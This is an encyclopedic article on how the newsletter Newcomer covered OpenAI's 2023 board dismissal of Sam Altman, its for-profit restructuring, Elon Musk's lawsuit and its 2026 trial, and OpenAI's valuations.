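# Newcomer's coverage of OpenAI's for-profit restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

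## Newcomer and its defence of OpenAI's nonprofit board

Newcomer is a subscription newsletter on startups and venture capital that also runs a podcast and conferences. Eric Newcomer, a former Bloomberg reporter, founded it in 2020. It has covered the dispute over who controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and for whose benefit. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and started taking private investment in 2019, with the charity still in control. In October 2025 it turned its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, first sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in February 2024 over the turn towards profit. Three months earlier, Newcomer had published an essay defending the directors who had just dismissed Altman.

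### The newsletter and who pays for it

Eric Newcomer was the first employee of The Information, a technology news site, before spending six years at Bloomberg, according to his newsletter's description of itself. Madeline Renbarger was the first reporter he hired, and by mid-2026 Sources, another technology newsletter, listed Tom Dotan and Jonathan Weber as Newcomer writers too.

Newcomer charges $199 a year for a subscription but makes most of its money from events. The media writer Owens reported around late 2024, in *How Eric Newcomer scaled his startups newsletter into a $2 million business*, that events would supply at least three quarters of that year's revenue. The largest event is the Cerebral Valley AI Summit, which began in 2023 and runs twice a year, in San Francisco and New York. Venture capitalists pay $1,600 to attend and founders pay $150. HP and Oracle have been regular sponsors,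 and venture firms such as Greylock co-host the dinners. On its page for advertisers, Newcomer offers "direct access to the VCs" and lists a package of newsletter, podcast and video at $11,500.

So the investors whom Newcomer covers are also its customers and its hosts. Vinod Khosla's firm and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation were among the first backers of OpenAI's for-profit arm, and Newcomer advertises its interviews with both men. Altman came to the summit's speaker dinner two days before his dismissal, and Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who dismissed him, dropped out of the summit at the last minute. Ties like these give Newcomer access and a reason to protect it. They do not show that money shaped any of its judgments, and the November 2023 essay went against what OpenAI's investors wanted that weekend. Eric Newcomer expected it to make him less popular in Silicon Valley.

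Newcomer gives its view of the board in three pieces. *Sam Altman Forced Out of OpenAI*, which Eric Newcomer wrote on the flight home from the summit, is free to read and reprints part of a June 2021 Newcomer story about Altman. The essay *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time* is also free in full. *Musk Sues Altman...Google's Search Rivals See an Opening* (Eric Newcomer and Renbarger, 2024) is a subscribers' column of 1 March 2024, but the paywall comes at a chart near the end, well after the item on OpenAI.

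### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2023

The charity's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches human abilities in all areas, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, set at 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. All investors and employees signed agreements placing OpenAI's charter ahead of their own returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

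*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by the law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), traces the chain of companies through which the nonprofit exercised control. The nonprofit controlled a management company, which ran OpenAI LP as its general partner. The management company also managed a further subsidiary, in which OpenAI LP held a majority stake and Microsoft a minority. That subsidiary's operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

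Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, including $10 billion under a 2023 contract, and this money paid for much of OpenAI's computing capacity. *Non-profit motives*, a 2023 article in The Economist, explained that Microsoft's licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology and that OpenAI's directors decided when AGI had arrived.

Dismissing the chief executive was also up to the directors. Three of them, Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, left in 2023, reducing the board from nine members to six. The essay noted that these departures gave more weight to each remaining vote. The change was decisive because four votes were now enough for a majority, which would have taken five on the nine-member board.

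On Friday 17 November 2023 four directors used that majority to fire Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They said in a statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Greg Brockman, a co-founder, as chairman, and he resigned. Employees threatened to resign too, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who came with them. By the next Tuesday Altman was chief executive again, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat.

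### The essay's argument

Eric Newcomer published the essay during that gap, when much of Silicon Valley assumed Altman would return. The investor Ron Conway had compared Altman's dismissal to Apple's removal of Steve Jobs in 1985.

Eric Newcomer's essay starts from Altman's statement to Congress that a nonprofit governed OpenAI, which Altman had offered as a reason to trust the company. Newcomer reasoned that if OpenAI drew credibility from having such a board, people should expect the board to act when it thought something was wrong. He didn't count the investors' anger against the directors, since the point of a nonprofit board was that it "could act in a way that frustrates the company's investors". Sources also told him that some directors found Altman dishonest and unreliable, and felt they could not oversee a company whose chief executive they could not believe. On that account, the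 assurance given to Congress had already failed, because the board was working from information it did not trust. The possibility of catastrophe from very powerful AI made any such breakdown more serious.

The essay's point about investors holds up well. OpenAI told investors something close to this in its own paperwork in 2019, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley later testified that she had understood the organisation to be "structured to resist pressure from investors". The essay relied on anonymous sources and history for the separate question of whether the directors were right about Altman.

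It offered three precedents to show that these directors were "not the first people to question Altman's integrity". One was the departure of Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and others from OpenAI to found a rival, Anthropic. On this precedent, the essay mostly raises the question of what, or who, had worried them so much. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker gave a partial answer, attributing to Amodei and others the view that Altman has a "relentless will to power". Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) quotes the passage at length.

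The essay gives the break with Musk a single sentence, and it is the weakest of the three. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever, no ally of Altman's by 2023, testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". On that evidence, the quarrel was at least as much about Musk's wish for control as about Altman's honesty. However, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes an email from the same negotiations that supports the essay, in which Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that his stated reasons for wanting the chief executive's title had changed.

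### Altman's exit from Y Combinator

The third precedent was Altman's departure as president of Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that Paul Graham co-founded. Eric Newcomer had been writing about the departure since 2021. A source told him that Y Combinator had asked Altman to leave because he was "too absentee". The essay added complaints that Altman had invested aggressively alongside the accelerator and had tried to launch it in China.

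On 8 March 2019 Y Combinator announced that Altman would become chairman. Later that month he said he would become an adviser. In January 2020 Y Combinator's communications director edited his Wikipedia page to say that he had no affiliation with the firm. She told Eric Newcomer that the advisory role had been a real plan that "never moved forward".

Graham gave a different account in 2024. He wrote that Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI for years. When OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive, Jessica Livingston, Graham's wife and co-founder, told Altman that Y Combinator should find someone else if he meant to work on OpenAI full time, and Altman agreed. Graham added that they would also have been content if Altman had chosen Y Combinator.

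In both versions, Y Combinator raised the matter because Altman had two jobs, but they differ on whether he had a real choice. Graham's version does not explain why first the chairmanship and then the advisory role disappeared. It also fits awkwardly with the dates, since Y Combinator's notice came three days before OpenAI publicly announced the subsidiary, although Livingston may well have known of the plan earlier.

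Farrow and Marantz then reported that several partners had complained to Graham about Altman by 2018, and that Graham had told colleagues "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Graham denied that Altman left because of distrust. He recalled saying only that Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us", after Altman had told him that all the partners were happy and one of them said otherwise. Daring Fireball observed that Graham, despite his corrections, has not said that Altman is trustworthy.

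The essay used Altman's time at Y Combinator as evidence about his integrity, but in 2023 Newcomer had a story about his absence, his ambition and an exit that the firm had kept quiet. That story supports the claim that Altman had a history of fractious departures, but offers little evidence of whether he told the truth. The allegation that he lied came more than two years later, and the man who supposedly made it disputes that interpretation of his words.

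### The directors' evidence on candour

Eric Newcomer criticised the board for having "bungled the public communication" and for naming no particular grievance. He guessed that the decision had been building for some time and that no single hidden scandal was behind it.

Testimony at the 2026 trial of Musk's suit supported both guesses. Toner said by video that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", almost exactly what Eric Newcomer's sources had told him. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. The memo ran to 52 pages, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026),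 and Sutskever had discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, "for a long time".

The details that the board withheld in 2023 have come out gradually. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that Altman told the directors that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. The directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million startup fund, though Altman said that he did not benefit from it. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. She also said that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without a review by the joint safety committee, after Altman had told the board that no review was needed,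 according to Local News Matters (2026).

Altman disputes this account. He told the jury that he had not tried to deceive the board and attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. The directors' testimony was clearly useful to Musk's lawyers, and Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats when Altman returned. But several people who had worked closely with Altman gave similar evidence under oath, and it matches what sources told Newcomer within days of the dismissal, before Musk sued.

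The law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the affair much earlier, for a committee of the board that took over after Altman's return. It read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI kept the full report private but published a summary in March 2024, which said the old board's statement "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons. That finding is more credible because the same process ended in full confidence in Altman. The review also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This seems to conflict with Toner's testimony, but the two can be reconciled because her complaint was about candour, namely that Altman had not told the board the whole truth about safety.

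But the investigation also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer. It concluded that the dismissal was within their discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". In response, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024).

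### A case for the decision or for delay

Most of the essay's reasons support waiting. It argued that nobody outside the board knew enough, and that a weekend was too short to decide who should lead a company that might build AGI. These are reasons not to reverse the dismissal under pressure, but they do not show that the dismissal was right. The same reasoning also counts against the directors, who by WilmerHale's account had moved quickly and without hearing the other side, but the essay never applies it to them. Sutskever's year of gathering evidence only partly defends the directors, since Altman had no part in that process.

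Yet the last line goes further, asking for time so that the board can set out a future for OpenAI "without putting Altman back in charge", which assumes the answer that the delay was meant to find. By March 2024 Eric Newcomer was describing the piece as "a warning about reinstating Altman with unchecked power". That describes its mood fairly, but the evidence it had in November 2023 did not support so strong a claim. The best case for the directors came from the lawyers Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, who held that the directors acted responsibly in removing Altman if they could no longer supervise him well enough to tell whether he was serving the charity's purposes. The later testimony largely supports that condition, but leaves open whether they removed him in a sensible way.

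The essay acknowledged that waiting was also risky. Altman could start a new company and take the staff with him, which would leave "a decimated nonprofit" and give him more power than before. Eric Newcomer feared that this would be a "major setback for unique structures to control AI companies". Sutskever changed sides for much the same reason. He testified that he signed the letter for Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. More time would have helped the board only if the staff had stayed while it explained itself.

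Altman did not need a new company in the end. He testified that he made the old board's departure a condition of his return, The Mendocino Voice reported. On a podcast in 2024, he said that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this its own kind of governance failure. The capped-profit structure had required investors and employees to put the mission first while they stayed, but it could not stop them from leaving. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz pointed out that the employees who threatened to quit had a stake in a company worth $80 billion to $90 billion. Under the October 2025 structure, the nonprofit still has the formal power to appoint the for-profit company's directors and replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and Altman sits on both boards.

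## Newcomer's reading of Musk's lawsuit, and how the case ended

Musk first sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court on 29 February 2024. Eric Newcomer wrote about the lawsuit in the 1 March edition of the column he shares with Renbarger. He was surprised that Musk was "so eager to get back into a legal tussle" after failing to get out of buying Twitter in 2022, but he thought Musk "may have a better case" this time.

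That comparison set a low bar, because a suit could be much stronger than Musk's position in the Twitter case and still fail. Musk had signed a contract to buy Twitter, and he completed the purchase shortly before the trial was due to start. Eric Newcomer was firmer in predicting that, if Musk stuck with the OpenAI suit, it could be "a looming threat to OpenAI for years", because it raised questions about the company's governance, its dealings with Microsoft, its nonprofit status and whether it had reached AGI.

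Most of the item sets out what Musk's complaint argued about AGI, Microsoft and tax. Newcomer had only the complaint to go on, as OpenAI had not yet answered it. But he didn't mention that Musk had started a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers later made that rivalry central to their explanation of why Musk sued.

### Whether GPT-4 was already AGI

Musk argued in his complaint that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was AGI because it was smarter than most humans on a number of tasks. This mattered legally because Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI.

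Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that GPT-4 was not AGI and that the company was not effectively a Microsoft subsidiary. In court, OpenAI's lawyers called the "Founding Agreement" that Musk accused the company of breaking "a fiction Musk has conjured", as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI comes out swinging against ‘incoherent’ and ‘frivolous’ Elon Musk*. They added that Musk had supported a for-profit OpenAI as long as he controlled it, and had dropped the project when he didn't get his way.

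The argument that GPT-4 was AGI was weak under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. GPT-4 did well on many written exams, but it could not complete a long project by itself, and "a number of tasks" is far less than most economically valuable work. No court ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI, and by the time of the trial Musk was pursuing claims that did not depend on it being so.

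### OpenAI's reason to deny reaching AGI

Musk had a stronger argument about motive. If the nonprofit board found that AGI had arrived, it would cut off Microsoft, which paid for much of OpenAI's computing. Musk argued that the board therefore had "every reason to delay ever making a finding that OpenAI has attained AGI". He said AGI would be like "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, always a day away, and Microsoft would keep receiving OpenAI's latest work while the public got none of it.

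This argument works even if GPT-4 was nowhere near AGI, because the conflict of interest exists before the board has to decide anything. But the clause also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early. A declaration would have let it keep its most valuable models from a partner that was also a competitor, and the possibility of one was useful in negotiations. Which motive was stronger depended on how much OpenAI needed Microsoft. In early 2024 it needed Microsoft a great deal, so Musk's version was more plausible.

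The two companies rewrote the clause in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business arm. If OpenAI declares AGI, an independent panel of experts now has to verify it. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Microsoft was also to keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel confirmed AGI.

The panel protects Microsoft more than it addresses Musk's complaint. It can reject a premature declaration of AGI, but it cannot stop OpenAI from delaying one, because it reviews a declaration only after OpenAI makes it. The longer licence did more to weaken the motive for delay, since Microsoft would no longer lose the models when OpenAI declared AGI. But it did so by giving Microsoft the access to AGI that Musk had sued to prevent.

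Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again in late April 2026, as the trial opened. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a fixed total. After this change, little of the money between the two companies depended on whether anyone declared a model to be AGI.

### A charity as a cheap way to start a company

Eric Newcomer also highlighted Musk's warning in the complaint that OpenAI's tax-advantaged structure would become common if courts allowed it. Donors to an American charity can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, and the charity pays no tax on most of its income. Founders could therefore raise a startup's riskiest funding as donations, partly at taxpayers' expense, and bring in investors once the technology worked. Musk argued that taxpayers had already lost out this way, because OpenAI changed its status as soon as it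 neared a commercial product.

The advantage is smaller than it looks because ordinary companies can set early losses against later profits. Hetzner pointed out that Musk's Tesla had just booked a one-off gain of $5.9 billion for that reason. Donors also get no shares, which makes the method unattractive to anyone hoping for a return. OpenAI said it changed its structure because of the cost of competing with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

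OpenAI's main rivals have not copied its model. Anthropic and xAI both began as companies, and OpenAI gave up the capped-profit structure in 2025. The stronger part of Musk's argument was about fairness to the public, which had subsidised a charity for one purpose and might see the charity's assets used for another. That concern remained part of the federal case.

### From the first suit to the trial

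Musk withdrew the state suit in June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. On 5 August he filed a new one in the federal court for the Northern District of California, adding claims under the federal racketeering law (RICO) and other statutes. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed or narrowed many of his claims over the next year and a half.

Musk also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked OpenAI's conversion until the trial. Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 but offered to hold an early trial that autumn. Two days later, *Emergency pod* (Wiblin and Chan Loui, 2025) nonetheless described the ruling as a serious danger to OpenAI. The judge sounded sympathetic to Musk's complaint that the founders stood to gain from a conversion after disavowing "any intent to use OpenAI as a vehicle to enrich themselves". But her sympathy depended on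 whether Musk's donations gave him the right to sue.

A donor who dislikes what a charity does with a gift can normally only stop giving, as a legal expert told Fortune (2026). State attorneys general, in this case those of California and Delaware, are responsible for policing the charity. Chan Loui suspected that the judge had written her order partly to prompt them to act. If they didn't, Chan Loui said, the court could appoint a "special interest party" to represent the public instead.

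A donor can get around the rule by proving fraud, meaning that the charity lied when it took the money. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial, and her order quoted private notes Brockman made in 2017. In one he described "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The notes are damaging to Brockman, but they also show that by 2017 Musk and his co-founders were already fighting over the terms of a for-profit company.

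Musk then dropped his fraud claims on 25 April 2026, two days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Two claims against OpenAI and its founders remained, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk argued under the first that OpenAI had accepted his $38 million for a particular charitable purpose and then used it for something else, and under the second that Altman and Brockman had profited at the charity's expense. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

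Without the fraud claims, Musk no longer had to prove that anyone had lied to him at the outset. But Goldman (2026) explained in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that Musk still had to show that his conversations with Altman and Brockman had created a formal trust and that the restructuring had violated it. OpenAI's lawyers said the donations had come without conditions.

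### Three weeks in Oakland

Gonzalez Rogers split the trial in two. A jury of nine would hear the evidence on liability, and she would consider remedies without the jury. Musk asked for the removal of Altman and Brockman, a return to nonprofit status and damages of up to $150 billion, according to Fortune (2026), with the money going to a charitable trust.

Musk testified first, on 28 April. Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) quoted him as saying, "It's not OK to steal a charity." His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. Molo also pressed Brockman about his old journal, in which Brockman had written that launching a for-profit without Musk would be "morally bankrupt".

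Altman and Brockman told the jury that Musk had demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, and tried to merge it into Tesla. They said he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had a competitor to promote. Musk helped their case under cross-examination by conceding that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own, a practice called distillation. He said AI companies generally did this.

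Newcomer had a reporter in the courtroom. Renbarger and Dotan (2026) assessed the case in *The AI Trade Keeps on Giving* on 15 May, the day after closing arguments. They called OpenAI "a heavy favorite", because its lawyers had produced many messages showing that Musk took an active part in discussions about a for-profit arm. They wrote that this "complicates the 'breach' narrative". They also noted that betting markets gave Musk a one in three chance of winning.

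This was a good forecast, and it was more sceptical of Musk's case than Eric Newcomer had been in 2024. Renbarger and Dotan also explained that the jury was advisory and that the judge would make the final decision. But they did not mention the deadline for suing, which decided the case. The messages they thought important to the breach claim were just as useful on timing, because if Musk had helped to plan a for-profit OpenAI in 2017, he could hardly have been unaware of it until 2023.

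They also thought that OpenAI could win and still be damaged. Molo had told the jury that five witnesses, including Musk, considered Altman untrustworthy. The trial had also revealed that Altman and Brockman personally owned shares in Cerebras, a chip company from which OpenAI was buying billions of dollars of computing capacity. After Cerebras went public that week, their stakes were worth roughly $27.6 million and $24 million. The House Oversight Committee had already written to ask about Altman's conflicts of interest.

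Renbarger and Dotan's most speculative suggestion was that Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, had "passed the test" as a possible replacement for Altman. Taylor had testified calmly about the conversion and said that state officials had approved it. Eric Newcomer had noticed him in March 2024 as Musk's old opponent from the Twitter sale, when Taylor chaired Twitter's board.

### The verdict and the three-year limit

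The jury began deliberating on Monday 18 May and took less than two hours. Meanwhile, Gonzalez Rogers had started hearing testimony on remedies. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, was an hour into his testimony, explaining how he traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, when the clerk interrupted to say that the jury had a verdict. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) describes the scene and gives the clearest account of what the jurors decided.

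The jurors answered only the first question on the form, whether Musk had sued in time. California allows three years for a claim of breach of charitable trust. Musk filed the federal suit on 5 August 2024, so the claim was too late if he had known before 5 August 2021 about the conduct he complained of. Swift and Miller (2026) reported in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* that the jury found he had known before that date.

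The two sides disagreed about when the three-year limit for suing began. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it set up the for-profit in 2019. Three years from 2019 was 2022, about two years before the federal suit. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the caps on profit. That would have given him until 2026 to sue. But investors kept their capped profit rights, at least formally, until October 2025, so he needed the jury to accept that the 2023 contract had already made the caps meaningless.

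If the jury had counted three years back from Musk's first filing, the state suit he withdrew, its cutoff would have been the end of February 2021, about five months earlier. This probably made no difference, since OpenAI relied on events from 2017 to 2019.

OpenAI had argued twice before that Musk sued too late, first when it asked the judge to dismiss the suit and again when it asked for judgment without a trial. Gonzalez Rogers refused both times because the parties disagreed about the facts, and she left the dispute to the jury. The jury's answer was only advisory, because a judge decides claims like Musk's. She accepted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, "as untimely". She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, which was why she had been prepared to dismiss "on the spot".

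Both sides then overstated what had happened. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, said the decision was substantive, and he had a point, because the jury weighed evidence about what Musk knew and did not believe his account. But Savitt also said the verdict confirmed that OpenAI is "a not-for-profit, mission-driven organization", which the jurors were never asked to decide. Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality" and wrote that there was no question Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, only "WHEN they did it". The jury did not find that either; it found that Musk had known of the alleged wrongdoing for too long before he sued.

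### The appeal and the longer fight

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to avoid "creating a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). A ruling that one donor sued too late creates no such precedent, because it leaves open whether a charity may do what OpenAI did. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be hard to win because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. It is unclear how far the appeal had got by December 2026.

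Musk's companies have also sued OpenAI. In July 2026 xAI appealed the dismissal of its trade-secret suit to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). SpaceXAI, formed when xAI merged with SpaceX, was still pursuing antitrust claims against OpenAI in Texas that autumn over Apple's deal to put ChatGPT on the iPhone. It had settled with Apple, and Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reports that OpenAI asked the court for the settlement terms.

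Eric Newcomer was right that Musk could trouble OpenAI for years. Counting both versions, the suit he wrote about took more than two years to reach a verdict, and it made private journals and old quarrels public. But it did not stop the conversion, which OpenAI completed six months before the trial began.

His suggestion that Musk "may have a better case" is harder to judge. Gonzalez Rogers thought the case was strong enough for a trial, but a Fortune colleague whom Goldman quotes said most legal analysts considered it weak. Molo still believes he would have won if the jury had reached the question of the charitable trust, which nobody has ruled on.

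## Investors, the conversion plan and Musk's bid

In October 2024, two months after Musk filed his federal suit, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Eric Newcomer thought the new investors were overpaying. In *The Bear Case for OpenAI at $157 Billion* (2024), a column for subscribers published on 9 October, he wrote that they were "making a mistake".

### The bear case at $157 billion

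Eric Newcomer wanted to know whether OpenAI would turn out like Uber, which lost billions before it made a profit, or like WeWork, the office-rental company whose sceptics proved right. Less than a year earlier, he had been optimistic enough to accept a $75 billion handicap in return for picking OpenAI first in a sports-style draft of AI startups at the Cerebral Valley summit. OpenAI's valuation had since risen by $71 billion, from $86 billion to $157 billion, which almost covered the handicap.

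Eric Newcomer took the bull case from Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter had invested in the round. Gerstner said that OpenAI's revenue was growing faster than Google's or Facebook's had in their early years. ChatGPT had 250 million weekly users, twice as many as Google was estimated to have when it went public, and OpenAI had spent little on marketing to get them. OpenAI forecast revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025. Its $157 billion valuation was about 13.5 times that figure, and Facebook had gone public at 13 times its next year's revenue of $7.8 billion. Newcomer conceded that the price was "not exactly crazy".

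The comparison with Facebook is weaker than the two multiples suggest. Facebook was already profitable when it listed in 2012, and revenue is worth more when some of it becomes profit. Eric Newcomer evidently had the same worry, because he began the bear case under the heading "A Money Losing Machine". The free part of the column ends there. A week later he discussed the argument for about ten minutes on the newsletter's podcast with Jon McNeill, a former Tesla and Lyft executive. He put his view more mildly in the description of that episode, *Bullish on AI, Bullish on Self-Driving, But Apprehensive About OpenAI & Tesla*, writing that investors should be "more bearish" at that price.

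### Paper gains and real losses

OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025, about 13% more than Gerstner had forecast, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). In November 2026 it raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, less than the $1.4 trillion it had first sought, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The new valuation was still eight times the one Eric Newcomer had called a mistake. Investors from October 2024 have gained somewhat less than eightfold on paper, because OpenAI has issued many new shares since then.

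OpenAI's revenue has grown faster than its valuation. In October 2024 investors valued the company at about 42 times that year's expected revenue of $3.7 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue reached $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Four such quarters would bring in $40 billion, and a valuation of $1.25 trillion is about 31 times that.

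But OpenAI's losses still exceed its revenue. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that its operating loss for the same quarter was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from roughly $1.50 to $1.09 in those three months, but The Wall Street Journal still judged that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability", as quoted by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

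So Eric Newcomer was wrong about the price, at least for anyone who could sell at a later price. But his comparison of OpenAI with Uber and WeWork was about whether a big business could become profitable, and OpenAI hasn't yet shown whether it can.

Newcomer's *OpenAI Is Now the Tech Economy's Atlas, Holding Valuations on its Shoulders* (Dotan, 2025) later made a good case that OpenAI could keep raising money despite its losses because so many companies' valuations "would plummet if it fails". Oracle had a contract to receive $300 billion from OpenAI over five years, and Nvidia had just promised to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would buy its chips. OpenAI's next big round fitted this account. Of the $122 billion it raised by April 2026, Amazon committed $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).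 Both companies sell what OpenAI needs for its data centres, so their money is weaker evidence that OpenAI will be profitable than the same amount from an investor with nothing to sell it.

A stock market listing would let the earlier investors turn their gains into cash. In October 2025, *OpenAI's Challenge* (Weber, Renbarger and Dotan, 2025) discussed a Reuters report that OpenAI could list as early as the second half of 2026 at a valuation of around $1 trillion, and warned of "a thousand contingencies". By May 2026, Renbarger and Dotan expected a listing in 2027, and OpenAI later set the same timetable. The Decoder reported that Altman told staff progress on self-improving AI might be a good reason to stay private for longer. OpenAI eventually passed $1 trillion in a private round, but it has another reason to list, because $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI either going public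 or reaching a technological milestone.

### The refund clause and the December plan

The investors of October 2024 bought into OpenAI's capped-profit structure rather than buying ordinary shares, and they required OpenAI to promise to leave that structure. If OpenAI did not complete its conversion within two years, they could ask for their $6.6 billion back, according to Obsolete's February 2025 newsletter article *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*. SoftBank attached a similar condition to $22.5 billion of later funding, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

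This clause matters to the bear case because it gave the buyers some protection if the conversion failed. It protected them much less if the business failed, since OpenAI could not have refunded them after running out of money. It also put OpenAI under pressure to change a structure that was meant to limit investors' influence.

OpenAI published its plan on 27 December 2024. In *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company*, Hays (2024) reported that the business would probably become a Delaware public benefit corporation and that the nonprofit would continue to exist but no longer control it. OpenAI explained that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

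A week later, Renbarger and Weber (2025) wrote in Newcomer's *A Key Fight for 2025* that OpenAI intended to become "a regular company" and would no longer belong to a nonprofit. This was legally imprecise, because a PBC is not quite a regular company and the nonprofit controlled the old business without owning much of it. In 2023 the nonprofit held about 2% of the equity, plus a right to all profit above the caps.

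The phrase was fair in substance. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which former OpenAI staff and outside advocates wrote, OpenAI's plan left the nonprofit with no more power than any minority shareholder. OpenAI had not committed to making its charitable mission the PBC's public purpose. If the PBC ignored its purpose, only shareholders could have sued.

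Renbarger and Weber were less accurate about the opposition. They wrote that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had backed Musk's suit through the advocacy group Encode, which considered the plan "a fraud on the charitable donors". But in the brief that Obsolete quotes at length, Encode argued instead that the public had a "profound interest" in a charity controlling AGI, and that the conversion would replace a duty to humanity with a duty to balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. It called control over AGI a "priceless" asset that the charity should not sell at all. (Obsolete's author disclosed that the Omidyar Network supported both him and Encode.) Encode filed as a friend of the court, an outsider offering a legal argument, so supporting its brief did not mean accepting Musk's claim that his co-founders had cheated him.

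The mistake matters because the two arguments fared differently. Musk dropped his fraud claims before the trial, whereas the attorneys general of Delaware and California were responsible for protecting the public's interest in the charity and could block the plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, also filed a brief in late December. She said she would review whether the conversion impaired OpenAI's charitable purpose and whether its terms were fair, and that Delaware would "not hesitate" to act. OpenAI had to satisfy Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, although Renbarger and Weber's headline called the dispute a showdown with Musk.

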